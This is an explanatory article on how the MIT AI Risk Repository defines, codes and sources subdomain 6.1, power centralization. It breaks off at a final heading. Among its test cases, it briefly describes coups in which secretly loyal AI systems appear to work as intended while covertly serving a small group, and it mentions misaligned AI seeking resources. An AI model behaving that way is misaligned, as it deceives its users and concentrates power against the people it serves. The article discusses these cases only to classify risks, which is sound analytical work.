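# Power centralization in the MIT AI Risk Repository: how subdomain 6.1 is defined, coded and sourced

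## How the AI Risk Repository collects and codes risks

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks from artificial intelligence. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several partner institutions built it by copying risks out of existing frameworks and sorting them under common headings. Heading 6.1, "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", covers the risk that AI concentrates power and resources in a few hands. The entries under it depend on rules that apply to the whole database, some of which matter more for power concentration than for other subjects.

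### Purpose and growth

Peter Slattery leads the project at MIT FutureTech, a research group. The partners are the University of Queensland, KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the work. At the launch, Slattery told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that writing on AI risk was scattered across journals, preprints and industry reports, and that decision-makers relying on incomplete overviews might develop "collective blind spots".

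The frameworks also used the same words for different risks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the version published in the journal *Patterns*, gives the example of "privacy", which in one framework means that a model leaks sensitive training data and in another means freedom from government surveillance. Someone who compares only the headings of the two frameworks will mistake these for the same risk.

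The Repository's first version appeared in August 2024 with 777 risks from 43 documents, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school. The project added thirteen documents in December 2024 and nine more the following spring. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), the revised preprint of March 2025, lists 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Another nine documents, added in December 2025, brought the total to 1,725 risks from 74 documents, as reported in the *Patterns* version. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) put that last addition at about 200 risks, but the published totals differ by only 113, so the round numbers in the project's announcements are unreliable for calculations.

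All these totals count entries. An entry is one category or subcategory of risk as listed in a source document. "Privacy risks" is one entry, and a subheading beneath it about leaking sensitive information is another. A hazard listed in twenty frameworks will appear at least twenty times. The number of entries under a heading therefore reflects how often a subject appears in the frameworks and how finely it is divided, not how likely or serious the risk is.

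### Which documents qualify

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. The search terms combined words for AI with words such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and words such as "risk" or "harm". This search, citation tracking and expert suggestions produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, software that learns from reviewers' early decisions and shows them the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped when, among other conditions, fifty records in a row were irrelevant. By then they had screened 7,945 records, leaving 9,343 unscreened. The team then assessed the full text of 91 documents, and 43 qualified: 21 from the database search, 13 from citation tracking and 9 from experts.

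Since then the collection has grown only through recommendations. The team received 122 between May 2024 and December 2025 and accepted 31. Only 21 of the present 74 documents came from the database search, so more of the collection comes from citations and personal suggestions than the label "systematic review" might suggest.

To be included, a document must propose its own structured classification of AI risks, and those risks must span several locations and industry sectors. The team excluded works that only discuss other people's frameworks, works on a single sector or AI tool, and works not in English. It also excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and editorials, because a pilot search suggested that they would add many records to screen but few relevant ones.

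The team also excluded documents that cover only one category of risk, a rule it added after registering its protocol. A paper solely about AI and the concentration of power therefore does not qualify. The entries in subdomain 6.1 come from broad frameworks, in which power concentration is usually one of many risks covered.

The Repository follows this rule somewhat loosely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, is among the 74 documents, even though all its entries fall in a single subdomain in Slattery and colleagues' coverage table. Still, readers are unlikely to find the specialist literature on a given risk in the Repository.

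The team copied the name and description of every category and subcategory word for word from each qualifying document. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* introduces the online database, which links each entry to its source document with quotations and page numbers. Readers can therefore check a classification against the text the coder used.

### Where the two taxonomies come from

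The frameworks the team collected divide risks in different ways. Some sort them by how they arise, with headings such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", while others sort them by the kind of harm, with headings such as "Misuse". The team found that neither type of heading could accommodate the other, so it built two taxonomies and coded the entries against both. The Causal Taxonomy records how a risk comes about, and the Domain Taxonomy records what kind of hazard or harm it is.

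For each taxonomy, the team used best-fit framework synthesis, a method that Carroll, Booth and Cooper demonstrated in health research in 2011. The researcher picks the published framework that best suits the purpose and codes the collected material against it. The researcher then looks for themes in the material that doesn't fit, revises the framework to include them, and codes again until the framework covers everything relevant. This is quicker than building categories from scratch, but the starting framework influences what the coders notice. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and try to limit it by keeping to each source's exact wording.

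The Causal Taxonomy began as Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The paper classifies dangerous AI systems into eight pathways, according to when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and why (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, through the system's own development). For example, using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under "post-deployment, on purpose".

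The team changed this grid a good deal as they used it. They first separated intent from cause. Coders then found that "cause" was still too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of what causes a risk, so they replaced it with "actor". Next, they reduced every factor to two main options and an "Other" category. Finally, an outside expert objected that "actor" blurs the distinction between AI agents and AI tools, just as a gun is not called an actor when a person shoots someone. The team then replaced "actor" with "entity".

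The team started the Domain Taxonomy from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, which divides language model risks into six areas. One coder classified entries in three rounds, covering 100, another 100 and the remaining 577, and the team revised the taxonomy after each round. The entries that fitted worst concerned technical failures, security weaknesses, competition between developers and failures of governance. The team added a seventh domain for problems in AI systems themselves, created new subdomains within the existing areas, and reworded labels that applied only to language models. Subdomain 6.1 got its current name during these revisions. The taxonomy had 23 subdomains after the three rounds, and the team later added a 24th for risks from AI systems that interact with each other.

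The seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Subdomain 6.1 is the first of six subdomains in the socioeconomic and environmental domain.

### Entity, intent and timing

The Causal Taxonomy assigns each entry one code each for entity, intent and timing. The definitions below follow the *Patterns* version, and the examples come from the supplement to the preprint.

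| Factor | Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | Developers choose poor training data |
| Entity | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk | A system generates harmful content |
| Entity | Other | The risk arises from human-AI interaction, or the source leaves the causing entity ambiguous or unstated | The complex software used to build language models has weaknesses that humans or AI could exploit |
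| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | Someone programs a system to deceive |
| Intent | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | A system develops biases because its training data are incomplete |
| Intent | Other | The source does not make the intent clear, or allows for both | External web tools raise privacy problems for applications that use them |
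| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment | Coding errors leave vulnerabilities in a model |
| Timing | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | People misuse a system for harmful purposes |
| Timing | Other | The risk spans both phases, or the source gives no clear time | Generative models need large amounts of electricity, cooling water and rare metals |

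The repository codes a risk as intentional if the outcome was expected, whether or not anyone meant harm. If a company sets out to dominate a market and succeeds, for example, its dominance counts as intentional. This matters a great deal for power concentration, because much of the conduct involved is ordinary commercial or political ambition.

The timing code depends on what counts as deployment. Yampolskiy did not define the term, and Slattery and colleagues took it to mean that end users, not just developers, are using the product. In the *Patterns* version, they concede that the line between pre-deployment and post-deployment is artificial, since developers now retrain and update models already in use.

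The definition of "Other" in the entity column has changed. In the preprint, it covered risks with "some other reason" behind them, or an ambiguous one. The *Patterns* version adds risks that arise from the interaction of humans and AI, where neither alone is responsible. The project's website still has the older wording, and 65 of the 74 documents were already in the database while the preprint's definition was in use. Reading "Other" as "not clearly human and not clearly AI" is therefore safer than reading it as a judgement that both were jointly responsible.

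### The coding rules

Three team members coded the entries. Each entry had a single coder, who discussed it with the others where necessary. Slattery and colleagues name this arrangement as a possible source of error.

The main rule is that the coder records what the source says. If a framework warns that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries but doesn't say whose decisions would cause this, the coder should not infer who is responsible, even if the answer seems obvious. The codes therefore describe how authors present a risk, not what causes it.

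In the Causal Taxonomy, the coder enters "Other" for a factor when a source presents a risk as arising both before and after deployment, or both on purpose and by accident. The same code is used when a source doesn't specify the factor, so "Other" doesn't distinguish between the two cases. The Domain Taxonomy has no "Other" option. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap and that AI-generated disinformation, for instance, belongs to both misinformation and malicious use. The coder must still choose the single most relevant place, although a few entries have only a domain and no subdomain. Filtering the database for one subdomain will therefore miss entries that touch on its subject but are coded elsewhere.

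The team coded 1,480 of the 1,725 entries (86%) against the Causal Taxonomy and 1,506 (87%) against the Domain Taxonomy. Of those without causal codes, 136 gave too little information and 87 did not describe a risk, such as the heading "governance - regulation", which did not explain the danger. Some were too broad. The example in the *Patterns* version is "damage to political and economic institutions", which could well have been related to concentrated power. The Repository has no codes for likelihood or severity, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative has a separate dataset in which 272 experts rank the risks by severity.

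### An invented entry, coded step by step

The following sentence is invented: "A handful of companies may buy up most of the world's advanced AI chips to keep rivals out of the market, so that the profits from AI go to their owners."

The coder first identifies whose decision or action causes the risk. The companies buy the chips, and people run the companies, so the entity is human. The coder then classifies the risk as intentional because, in the sentence, the companies' goal is to keep rivals out and the concentration of profits is the expected result. Timing is coded as "Other" because companies use such chips both to train new models and to run finished ones, and the sentence could refer to either use.

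The last step is to code the domain. The harm is socioeconomic, and within that domain the coder would most likely choose subdomain 6.1, because the sentence is about who ends up with the market and the money. Competition for chips might also count as competitive dynamics (subdomain 6.4), but 6.4 covers rivalry that leads developers to release unsafe systems, which the sentence doesn't mention.

Without the phrase "to keep rivals out of the market", the sentence would no longer state a goal. A coder might strongly suspect one but, under the rule against inference, would probably code the intent as "Other", even though the purchases and their effect on the market would be the same.

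## What subdomain 6.1 covers and where it ends

The invented sentence about AI chips was easy to place because it described both a few companies gaining control of a market and their owners collecting the profits. Many real entries describe only one of these. Whether they belong in subdomain 6.1 depends on how a coder interprets its definition and on what the neighbouring subdomains already cover.

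### The short definition

Slattery and colleagues define each subdomain in a sentence or two, and the wording for 6.1 has not changed since the Repository's first version. That definition describes the concentration of "power and resources" without defining either word, so market share, money, computing power, political authority and military force can all count.

Subdomain 6.1 covers the concentration of power and resources in "certain entities or groups", especially those that own powerful AI systems or have access to them. The word "especially" means that others can count too, such as a landowner who grows rich by leasing sites for data centres. The definition also sets no threshold for how concentrated power must be, so it includes both five firms that dominate a market and one ruler who dominates a country, although few people would regard these as the same problem.

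The concentration must be "AI-driven", which can happen in at least two ways. An AI system can be an asset that other people need, so its owner can set the price and turn customers away. It can also be a tool, as when a police force uses face recognition to track a government's opponents. The definition does not require the conduct to be unlawful or even deliberate.

In the definition, the result is "inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality". On a strict reading, a concentration of power that left everyone equally well off would fall outside 6.1. But the coders seem to have treated unequal benefits as a typical result rather than a requirement. PromptRiskDB, a third-party website that republishes entries from the database, has one under 6.1 headed "Concentration of Authority". It is about using generative AI to strengthen authoritative power, and it mentions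 inequality only as something that such power "can also exacerbate".

Power also concentrates gradually, which makes it hard to find in records of events. A firm's slow rise to dominance, for example, has no single date on which someone could report it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents involving AI, uses the Repository's definitions to classify its cases automatically. Its counts by entity add up to 988 incidents, and the five domains it lists account for 948 of them. The socioeconomic and environmental domain is not among the five, so it and human-computer interaction together account for about 40 at most. A low count is unsurprising, though these figures are rough because the classification is automatic.

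### The long description

A supplement to the *Patterns* version describes each subdomain at greater length. One team member wrote these descriptions from the entries already coded, and the others reviewed them. The description of 6.1 is therefore closer to a summary of its entries than to a set of conditions for inclusion. It cites only documents from the original 43, so later updates to the database have added entries without changing the description.

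The argument's first step is that cutting-edge AI takes so much computing power, expertise, money and data that a handful of technology corporations or governments could monopolise the most valuable systems, along with the political and competitive advantages they bring. The strength of this step depends on whether those inputs stay scarce. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but also describes how it might ease. If progress comes to depend less on expensive training and more on the computing power a model uses while answering, more companies could compete to build the most advanced models. Strong commercial competition would also keep giving ordinary customers access to better models.

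The description also links who controls AI to how the systems behave. If a few organisations control AI, its instructions and data may reflect their narrow experience and priorities, and the systems may favour those organisations over the wider population. This doesn't follow from concentrated control alone, because a company that sells to the whole world has a commercial reason to serve people unlike its own staff.

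Slattery and colleagues then turn to inequities in present-day systems that fall hardest on historically disadvantaged groups. These inequities involve language, culture, knowledge, paywalls, and access to hardware or the internet, and they could become entrenched as AI spreads into more applications. If AI becomes part of essential services, such as welfare, tax filing, insurance and hospitals, many more people could lose proper access to resources they depend on. None of this requires a monopoly, since a badly designed welfare system can refuse valid claims even in a country with hundreds of competing AI companies.

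The description ends with the risk that centralised AI systems could allow governments, or other actors with enough power, to take censorship, oppression and surveillance too far. Over time, people may come to accept these measures as normal, checks on abuse of power may weaken or disappear, and a totalitarian regime may develop. A regime that has built AI deep into its means of social control could be extremely difficult to dismantle.

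### How power entered the name

The break in the middle of the description goes back to the Repository's starting point, Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy of language model risks. That taxonomy had a heading called "Disparate access to benefits due to hardware, software, skill constraints", which did not mention power. It was the last heading in its area, numbered 6.4, and Weidinger and colleagues classed it as a risk they anticipated rather than one they had observed.

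After the first round of coding, the team called subdomain 6.1 "Unfair distribution of benefits". Their tables don't show which old heading each new one came from, but only one heading in Weidinger and colleagues' socioeconomic area mentions benefits. The new name was already broader than that heading, since benefits can be unfairly distributed for reasons unrelated to hardware, software or skill. The team renamed the subdomain "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" after the second round and kept that name after the third.

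Slattery and colleagues give reasons for the changes in each round, but none for adding power. The second round's general aim of making labels fit more than language models hardly explains the addition, because access to benefits can be unequal with any kind of AI. More likely, the coder kept finding entries about concentrated power and had no better place for them. The present short definition also uses "access" for something powerful groups have, whereas Weidinger and colleagues' heading used it for something disadvantaged people lack.

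The name now joins power centralization with unfair distribution of benefits, though one can occur without the other. Suppose a government owns the only advanced AI system in a country, shares the income from it equally among all citizens, and gives none of them a say in how to use it. The benefits are distributed fairly, but power is highly concentrated. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* could cover such a case because its definition doesn't depend on how benefits are distributed. It requires that AI enable an actor to acquire power, that the actor use that power to disempower a majority of people, and that the disempowerment become structurally entrenched.

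The database entry "Access and Opportunity risks", which PromptRiskDB reproduces, covers inequities in present-day AI systems and the likelihood that advanced AI assistants will inherit them unless designers intervene. The coder assigned it to 6.1, even though some people could benefit less from the technology than others without anyone gaining power over anyone else.

Spreading the benefits of AI more evenly may not make power less concentrated. Free access to a good chatbot, for example, would share the benefits more widely but leave the chatbot's owner as powerful as before, perhaps more so. The textbook section *Distribution*, from the AI Safety Book, separately discusses the distribution of costs and benefits, of access to powerful AI, and of power. It also points out that wider access to advanced AI makes it more likely that someone will use it to do harm.

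### The neighbours within the domain

The table compares 6.1 with the other five socioeconomic and environmental subdomains. The definitions are shortened from Slattery and colleagues, and the ancestors are headings in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, matched to the subdomains by wording. The dividing questions are an unofficial interpretation of the definitions.

| Subdomain | Definition, shortened | Ancestor | Dividing question |
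|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups, with unequal benefits as a result | Disparate access to benefits due to hardware, software, skill constraints | Is the concern who controls AI, or who can obtain its benefits? |
| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Widespread use of AI causes social and economic inequality, for example by automating jobs or making them worse | Increasing inequality and negative effects on job quality | Does the harm reach people through their work? |
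| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | AI creates economic or cultural value and destabilises systems that rely on human effort | Undermining creative economies | Does human skill or creativity itself lose value? |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Developers or states race for advantage and become likelier to release unsafe systems | None; new in the Repository | Does the harm come from rivals hurrying? |
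| 6.5 Governance failure | Regulation and oversight fail to keep pace with AI | None; new in the Repository | Does the fault lie with the institutions that should oversee AI? |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | Developing and running AI damages the environment | Environmental harms from operating LMs | Does the harm fall on the natural environment? |

The numbers are a trap for anyone who compares the two taxonomies, because Weidinger and colleagues' own 6.1 is the environmental heading.

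Subdomain 6.3 is fairly easy to separate from 6.1. If an illustrator loses commissions because a model can imitate her style, her effort has lost value, and the entry belongs in 6.3 no matter how many companies sell such models. Environmental harm is even easier to separate, though it can be unfairly distributed, as when pollution from a data centre falls mostly on a poor neighbourhood. Subdomain 6.6 still fits that case better, because the name and short definition of 6.1 refer only to benefits.

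Competitive dynamics and power concentration are nearly opposites, since a monopoly has no rivals to race against, but they are also successive stages of the same process. Developers may neglect safety while they compete, and once one of them has won, the danger is what it can do with its power. An entry that covers both stages could be coded under either subdomain.

Subdomain 6.1 is hard to separate from 6.5 because their long descriptions overlap. The description of 6.1 includes the weakening of checks and balances, which sounds like a failure of governance, and the description of 6.5 includes technology companies' knowledge advantage over regulators, which sounds like power. The most workable division is by cause. An entry belongs in 6.1 if concentrated power weakens the institutions, and in 6.5 if the institutions were too slow or ill-informed from the start.

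### Two subdomains about inequality

The border with 6.2 is the hardest to draw, because both definitions include inequality. In 6.1 the inequality follows from concentration of power, and in 6.2 from the widespread use of AI, chiefly through its effect on jobs. The coder therefore has to look at the cause. One entry, reproduced in PromptRiskDB as *Unequal distribution of harms and benefits*, has a title that would suit either subdomain. The coder placed it in 6.1, and its text describes a feedback loop toward monopoly, in which actors with more data, computing power and talent build better products, win a larger share of the market, and can then acquire still more of those resources.

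Other entries are less helpful for telling where 6.1 ends. One, "Equality and inequality", also on PromptRiskDB, compares AI assistants with the telephone, which made it easier to talk to other people who had one but did not automate job applications, rent negotiations and psychotherapy. Assistants could therefore affect inequality in many more ways at once. The coder put this entry in 6.1, although the name of 6.2 begins with "Increased inequality".

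Some sources join power and inequality in a single risk, and PromptRiskDB lists two such entries under 6.1. One, "Economic Power Centralisation and Inequality", is about gaps between AI developers and the companies that build on their models, between individuals, and between countries. The other is about the risk that AI could make both power concentration and inequality more extreme than they are today. Three or four entries are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that mixed cases tend to be placed in 6.1. The coder could assign a broader heading to a domain without choosing a subdomain. For example, PromptRiskDB's *Risk area 6* covers Weidinger and colleagues' whole environmental and socioeconomic area, including automation, employment and energy use, and has no specific subdomain.

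Better coding would not remove the problem, because the same event can fall under both subdomains. 80,000 Hours explains that automation by default sends less money to workers and more to the owners of capital, who may become more powerful as a result. The workers' loss belongs in 6.2 and the owners' gain in 6.1. Subdomain 6.2 also involves power, since its definition includes "exploitative dependencies" between workers and employers, and its long description mentions people who accept lower pay and worse conditions because they fear AI will replace them.

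Experts in the project's own survey also mixed power centralization with inequality. The labels in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "power centralization" and "inequality & unemployment", make the two subjects look further apart than they are. One comment on inequality was about wealth "for those who own and control AI systems", and one on power centralization was about AI developers capturing the benefits of their technology. The experts placed power centralization among the five risks with the most severe expected harms. But the survey's definition of it still included unequal benefits, so we can't tell from the ranking whether concentrated power or unequal benefits worried them.

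### Borders with other domains

Subdomain 1.3, "Unequal performance across groups", covers systems that work less well for some people than for others. Language models that perform poorly in languages with little training data are a standard example. This subdomain overlaps with 6.1, because the long description of 6.1 lists language among the sources of inequity and the definition of 1.3 includes "reduced benefits". The clearest test is whether the person can use the system at all. Poor answers in someone's own language are a performance problem (1.3), while a subscription she cannot afford is an access problem (6.1). The test does not fully separate the two, because Slattery and colleagues include a "complete inability to use and benefit from the system" in their description of 1.3.

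Surveillance and censorship appear in both 6.1 and 4.1, "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". Subdomain 4.1 covers the act of using AI to spy, censor or spread propaganda in order to manipulate politics, opinion or behaviour. In 6.1, the same acts are consequences of centralised control. For example, a description of how a secret police force might read everyone's messages belongs in 4.1, while an account of how control over a country's AI systems frees its government from constraint belongs in 6.1. Many sources will include both, because surveillance helps governments keep the power that lets them carry it out.

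Subdomain 6.1 differs from 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", in who ends up with the power. Under 7.1, a misaligned system, whose goals differ from those of its designers or users, may seek money, energy or other resources for its own ends. The definition of 6.1 suggests that the power goes to people, companies or states, because its typical holders of power own AI systems or have access to them. Its word "entities" could literally include a misaligned system, though, particularly as the Causal Taxonomy counts AI as a possible entity.

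### Four test cases

The placements below apply the published definitions to four short cases. They are not codes from the database, and another coder could reasonably disagree with some of them.

The case where a few firms own most of the computing power belongs in 6.1, because computing power is a resource with few owners and is the first input in the long description. 80,000 Hours includes a version of this case in a fictional scenario, where a merger would give one company control of 60% of the computing power used to train and run AI systems in the United States. The case would be placed elsewhere only if the source described a different risk, such as the electricity that the machines consume (6.6).

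*Automation lowers wages* fits 6.2 better, because the harm comes through work and nobody in the sentence gains control of anything. 80,000 Hours, however, argue that governments now have an economic reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes, and that this reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. In that argument, people lose political influence as well as income when demand for labour falls. If a source is mainly concerned with the lost influence, 6.1 fits better.

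*Two laboratories each rush to release a model before the other.* This is 6.4, because the rivalry makes an unsafe release more likely. It would move towards 6.1 if the source were concerned with what the winner gains. For example, 80,000 Hours discusses the possibility that the first developer to automate AI research could improve its systems so quickly that competitors never catch up. The laboratories would be behaving in the same way, but the harm would be a lasting concentration of capability.

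*A small group uses an AI workforce to seize a state.* Large undertakings have so far needed many people, and those people can refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. 80,000 Hours argue that a group with enough capable AI systems could take over a government with no human help beyond its own members. This scenario fits best in 6.1, because AI concentrates power in a group that has access to it, but the fit is loose. The short definition ends with unequal benefits, which are minor compared with the loss of self-government. The long description covers totalitarian rule, but there it comes about as people gradually accept surveillance, not through a sudden seizure of power.

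The method of the coup could also make the entry fit another subdomain. If the group hacks into military AI systems, 2.2 (security vulnerabilities and attacks) becomes a candidate. If it uses those systems as weapons, so does the weapons subdomain, which is 4.2 in the *Patterns* version but 4.3 on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website. 80,000 Hours also describe coups that use secretly loyal AI systems, which appear to work as intended while covertly serving one person or a small group. For these coups, 6.1 is still a better choice than 7.1. The systems would act against their users' goals, which matches part of the definition of 7.1, but they would be carrying out the orders of whoever they secretly served, who would end up with the power.

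## Which documents supply the entries in 6.1

Twenty-nine of the Repository's 74 source documents supply at least one entry to subdomain 6.1. The earliest is a 2018 report by the insurer Allianz, and the latest appeared in 2025. Some describe the risk that people could be unable to afford or reach AI systems, and others the risk that governments could use such systems to silence opponents. Several documents share authors, so fewer than 29 separate groups have raised the subject.

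### How common the subject is

In the *Patterns* version, Slattery and colleagues report that 6.1 holds 4% of the risks and appears in 41% of the documents. In August 2024, it held the same share of the risks but appeared in 37% of the documents. A document counts towards the document percentage if it has at least one entry in 6.1, so a framework with one paragraph on monopoly counts as much as one with a whole chapter.

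The printed figure of 41% is slightly too high. A report by the AI Verify Foundation on a credit risk model and Sharma's 2024 article *Benefits or concerns of AI* contained no risks that the team could sort by domain, which leaves 72 documents. 29 of 72 is 40%, while 29 of 71 is 41%, so the team may have left out one more document when it calculated the percentages.

These figures are typical for the Repository. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, so the average subdomain appears in about a third of the documents. If the entries were spread evenly, each subdomain would hold just over 4% of them. In August 2024, power concentration ranked between unfair discrimination, which appeared in 63% of documents, and competitive dynamics, which appeared in 12%.

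The rise from 37% to 41% is weak evidence of growing interest. In the first version, 15 of 41 documents had entries in 6.1. The team has since added 31 documents with codable risks, and 14 of those (45%) have entries in 6.1. But some of the additions, such as a 2022 survey by Clarke and Whittlestone and a 2023 literature review by Maas, are older than documents already in the collection. The people who recommended the additions may also have favoured the kind of broad report that mentions power.

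The team found seven of the 29 documents through the original database search, six through citations and two through experts. The other 14 are the later recommendations.

### What the documents warn about

PromptRiskDB lists 46 entries under 6.1 with their codes for intent and timing. It has no entries from three of the 29 documents: the Allianz report, a 2022 article on AI governance by Wirtz, Weyerer and Kehl, and a 2024 catalogue of risk sources by Gipiškis and colleagues. Its codes otherwise seem reliable. The official percentages for intent and timing in 6.1 fit a total of about 51 entries, and the missing documents could easily account for the other five.

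The list doesn't include entity codes, but readers can often infer them. In Slattery and colleagues' table of entity by intent, every intentional entry in 6.1 has a human cause. In the August 2024 version, every unintentional entry did too.

Three papers by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, supply one entry each. All three entries are coded as human, unintentional and post-deployment. Slattery and colleagues cite the papers for inequities in access to AI, such as those caused by paywalls.

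Coding a paywall as "unintentional" makes sense if the company charges for its model because it needs the revenue and excludes poorer users as a side effect. But the Repository counts a risk as intentional when the outcome was expected, and a company that sets a price surely expects that some people will be unable to pay it. Another coder could have chosen "intentional" under the same rules.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) supplies the entry about a feedback loop towards monopoly. According to PromptRiskDB, the coder classified the entry as human and intentional, with "Other" for timing. The text also applies the argument to countries: wealthier ones can invest more in AI, so they are likely to benefit sooner than developing economies, and the gap between them may widen.

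Clarke and Whittlestone write only that AI-driven industries "seem likely to tend towards monopoly", and the entry doesn't describe anyone trying to build one. The coder presumably reasoned that companies seek market share on purpose and that monopoly is the expected result. That reading is sensible, but it seems to go further than the rule against inferring intent allows. The survey's other entry in 6.1 is coded differently, as unintentional and post-deployment.

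Slattery and colleagues also cite *Generating Harms* (2023), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, on how the high cost of developing advanced AI might leave a few organisations in control. They cite Hogenhout's *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) and Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) on the danger of monopoly.

*State control.* *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), by Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, supplies two entries, including "Concentration of Authority". Both are coded as human and intentional, with timing coded as "post-deployment" for one and "Other" for the second. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, supplies one entry, coded as human and intentional, with timing "Other". Slattery and colleagues cite both documents for the risk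 of excessive censorship and surveillance.

The Repository's description cites only the Allianz report, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, for the most extreme outcome, a totalitarian regime. Anyone who cites the description for that claim is in effect citing an insurance company's outlook from 2018, though this is little evidence of how likely such a regime is.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, supplies six entries in 6.1, more than any other document on PromptRiskDB's list. One is coded as intentional, two as unintentional and three as "Other". Five are coded as post-deployment, which is natural for a report about assistants that people use.

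The official long description of 6.1 also relies heavily on this report, which appears in five of the description's eight groups of citations and is the only source for the point about essential services. The breadth of Gabriel and colleagues' report is a large part of why 6.1 may seem unfocused, covering topics from monopoly to tax filing. In August 2024, the report covered 16 of the 23 subdomains, more than any other document.

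*A taxonomy of systemic risks from general-purpose AI* (2025), by Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, supplies four entries, each with a different combination of intent and timing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, supplies two, both coded "Other" for intent and timing.

### The full list

The table groups the documents by the points Slattery and colleagues cite them for in their long description of 6.1. The exception is Clarke and Whittlestone's survey, which was added to the database later and is grouped by the text of its monopoly entry. The description does not cite the last fifteen documents. Thirteen of these were also added later, while the articles by Teixeira and by Wirtz were in the first version. The last column gives each document's number of entries on PromptRiskDB's list.

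| Main concern | Document | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Access gaps | Weidinger and colleagues (2021), *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* | 1 |
| Access gaps | Weidinger and colleagues (2022), *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* | 1 |
| Access gaps | Weidinger and colleagues (2023), *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* | 1 |
| Access gaps | Gabriel and colleagues (2024), *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* | 6 |
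| Control by a few | Hogenhout (2021), *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* | 1 |
| Control by a few | Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* | 2 |
| Control by a few | Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* | 1 |
| Control by a few | Electronic Privacy Information Center (2023), *Generating Harms* | 1 |
| Control by a few | Giarmoleo and colleagues (2024), *What ethics can say on artificial intelligence* | 2 |
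| State control | Allianz (2018), *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence* | Not listed |
| State control | Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | 1 |
| State control | Solaiman and colleagues (2023), *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems* | 2 |
| General inequality | Nah and colleagues (2023), *Generative AI and ChatGPT* | 1 |
| General inequality | Shelby and colleagues (2023), *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* | 1 |
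| Not cited | Teixeira and colleagues (2022), *An Exploratory Diagnosis of Artificial Intelligence Risks* | 1 |
| Not cited | Wirtz and colleagues (2022), *Governance of artificial intelligence* | Not listed |
| Not cited | Government Office for Science (2023), *Future risks of frontier AI* | 1 |
| Not cited | Maas (2023), *Advanced AI governance* | 1 |
| Not cited | Maham and Küspert (2023), *Governing General Purpose AI* | 2 |
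| Not cited | Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), *A collaborative, human-centred taxonomy of AI, algorithmic, and automation harms* | 2 |
| Not cited | Anwar and colleagues (2024), *Foundational challenges in assuring alignment and safety of large language models* | 1 |
| Not cited | Gipiškis and colleagues (2024), *Risk sources and risk management measures* | Not listed |
| Not cited | G'sell (2024), *Regulating under uncertainty* | 2 |
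| Not cited | *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) | 2 |
| Not cited | Leech and colleagues (2024), *Ten hard problems in artificial intelligence we must get right* | 4 |
| Not cited | Bengio and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report* | 2 |
| Not cited | Perlo and colleagues (2025), *Embodied AI* | 1 |
| Not cited | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI (2025), *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | 2 |
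| Not cited | Uuk and colleagues (2025), *A taxonomy of systemic risks from general-purpose AI* | 4 |

The groups are rough because many documents raise more than one concern. Slattery and colleagues also cite Solaiman's paper for the cost of developing AI, and Gabriel's report could go in three of the four groups. Giarmoleo's literature review is in the "control by a few" group because Slattery and colleagues cite it for the risk that AI will reflect the narrow outlook of whoever controls it.

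Documents by Gabriel et al., Leech et al. and Uuk et al. together supply 14 of the 46 entries, and 14 other documents supply one each.

### Why Critch and Russell are missing

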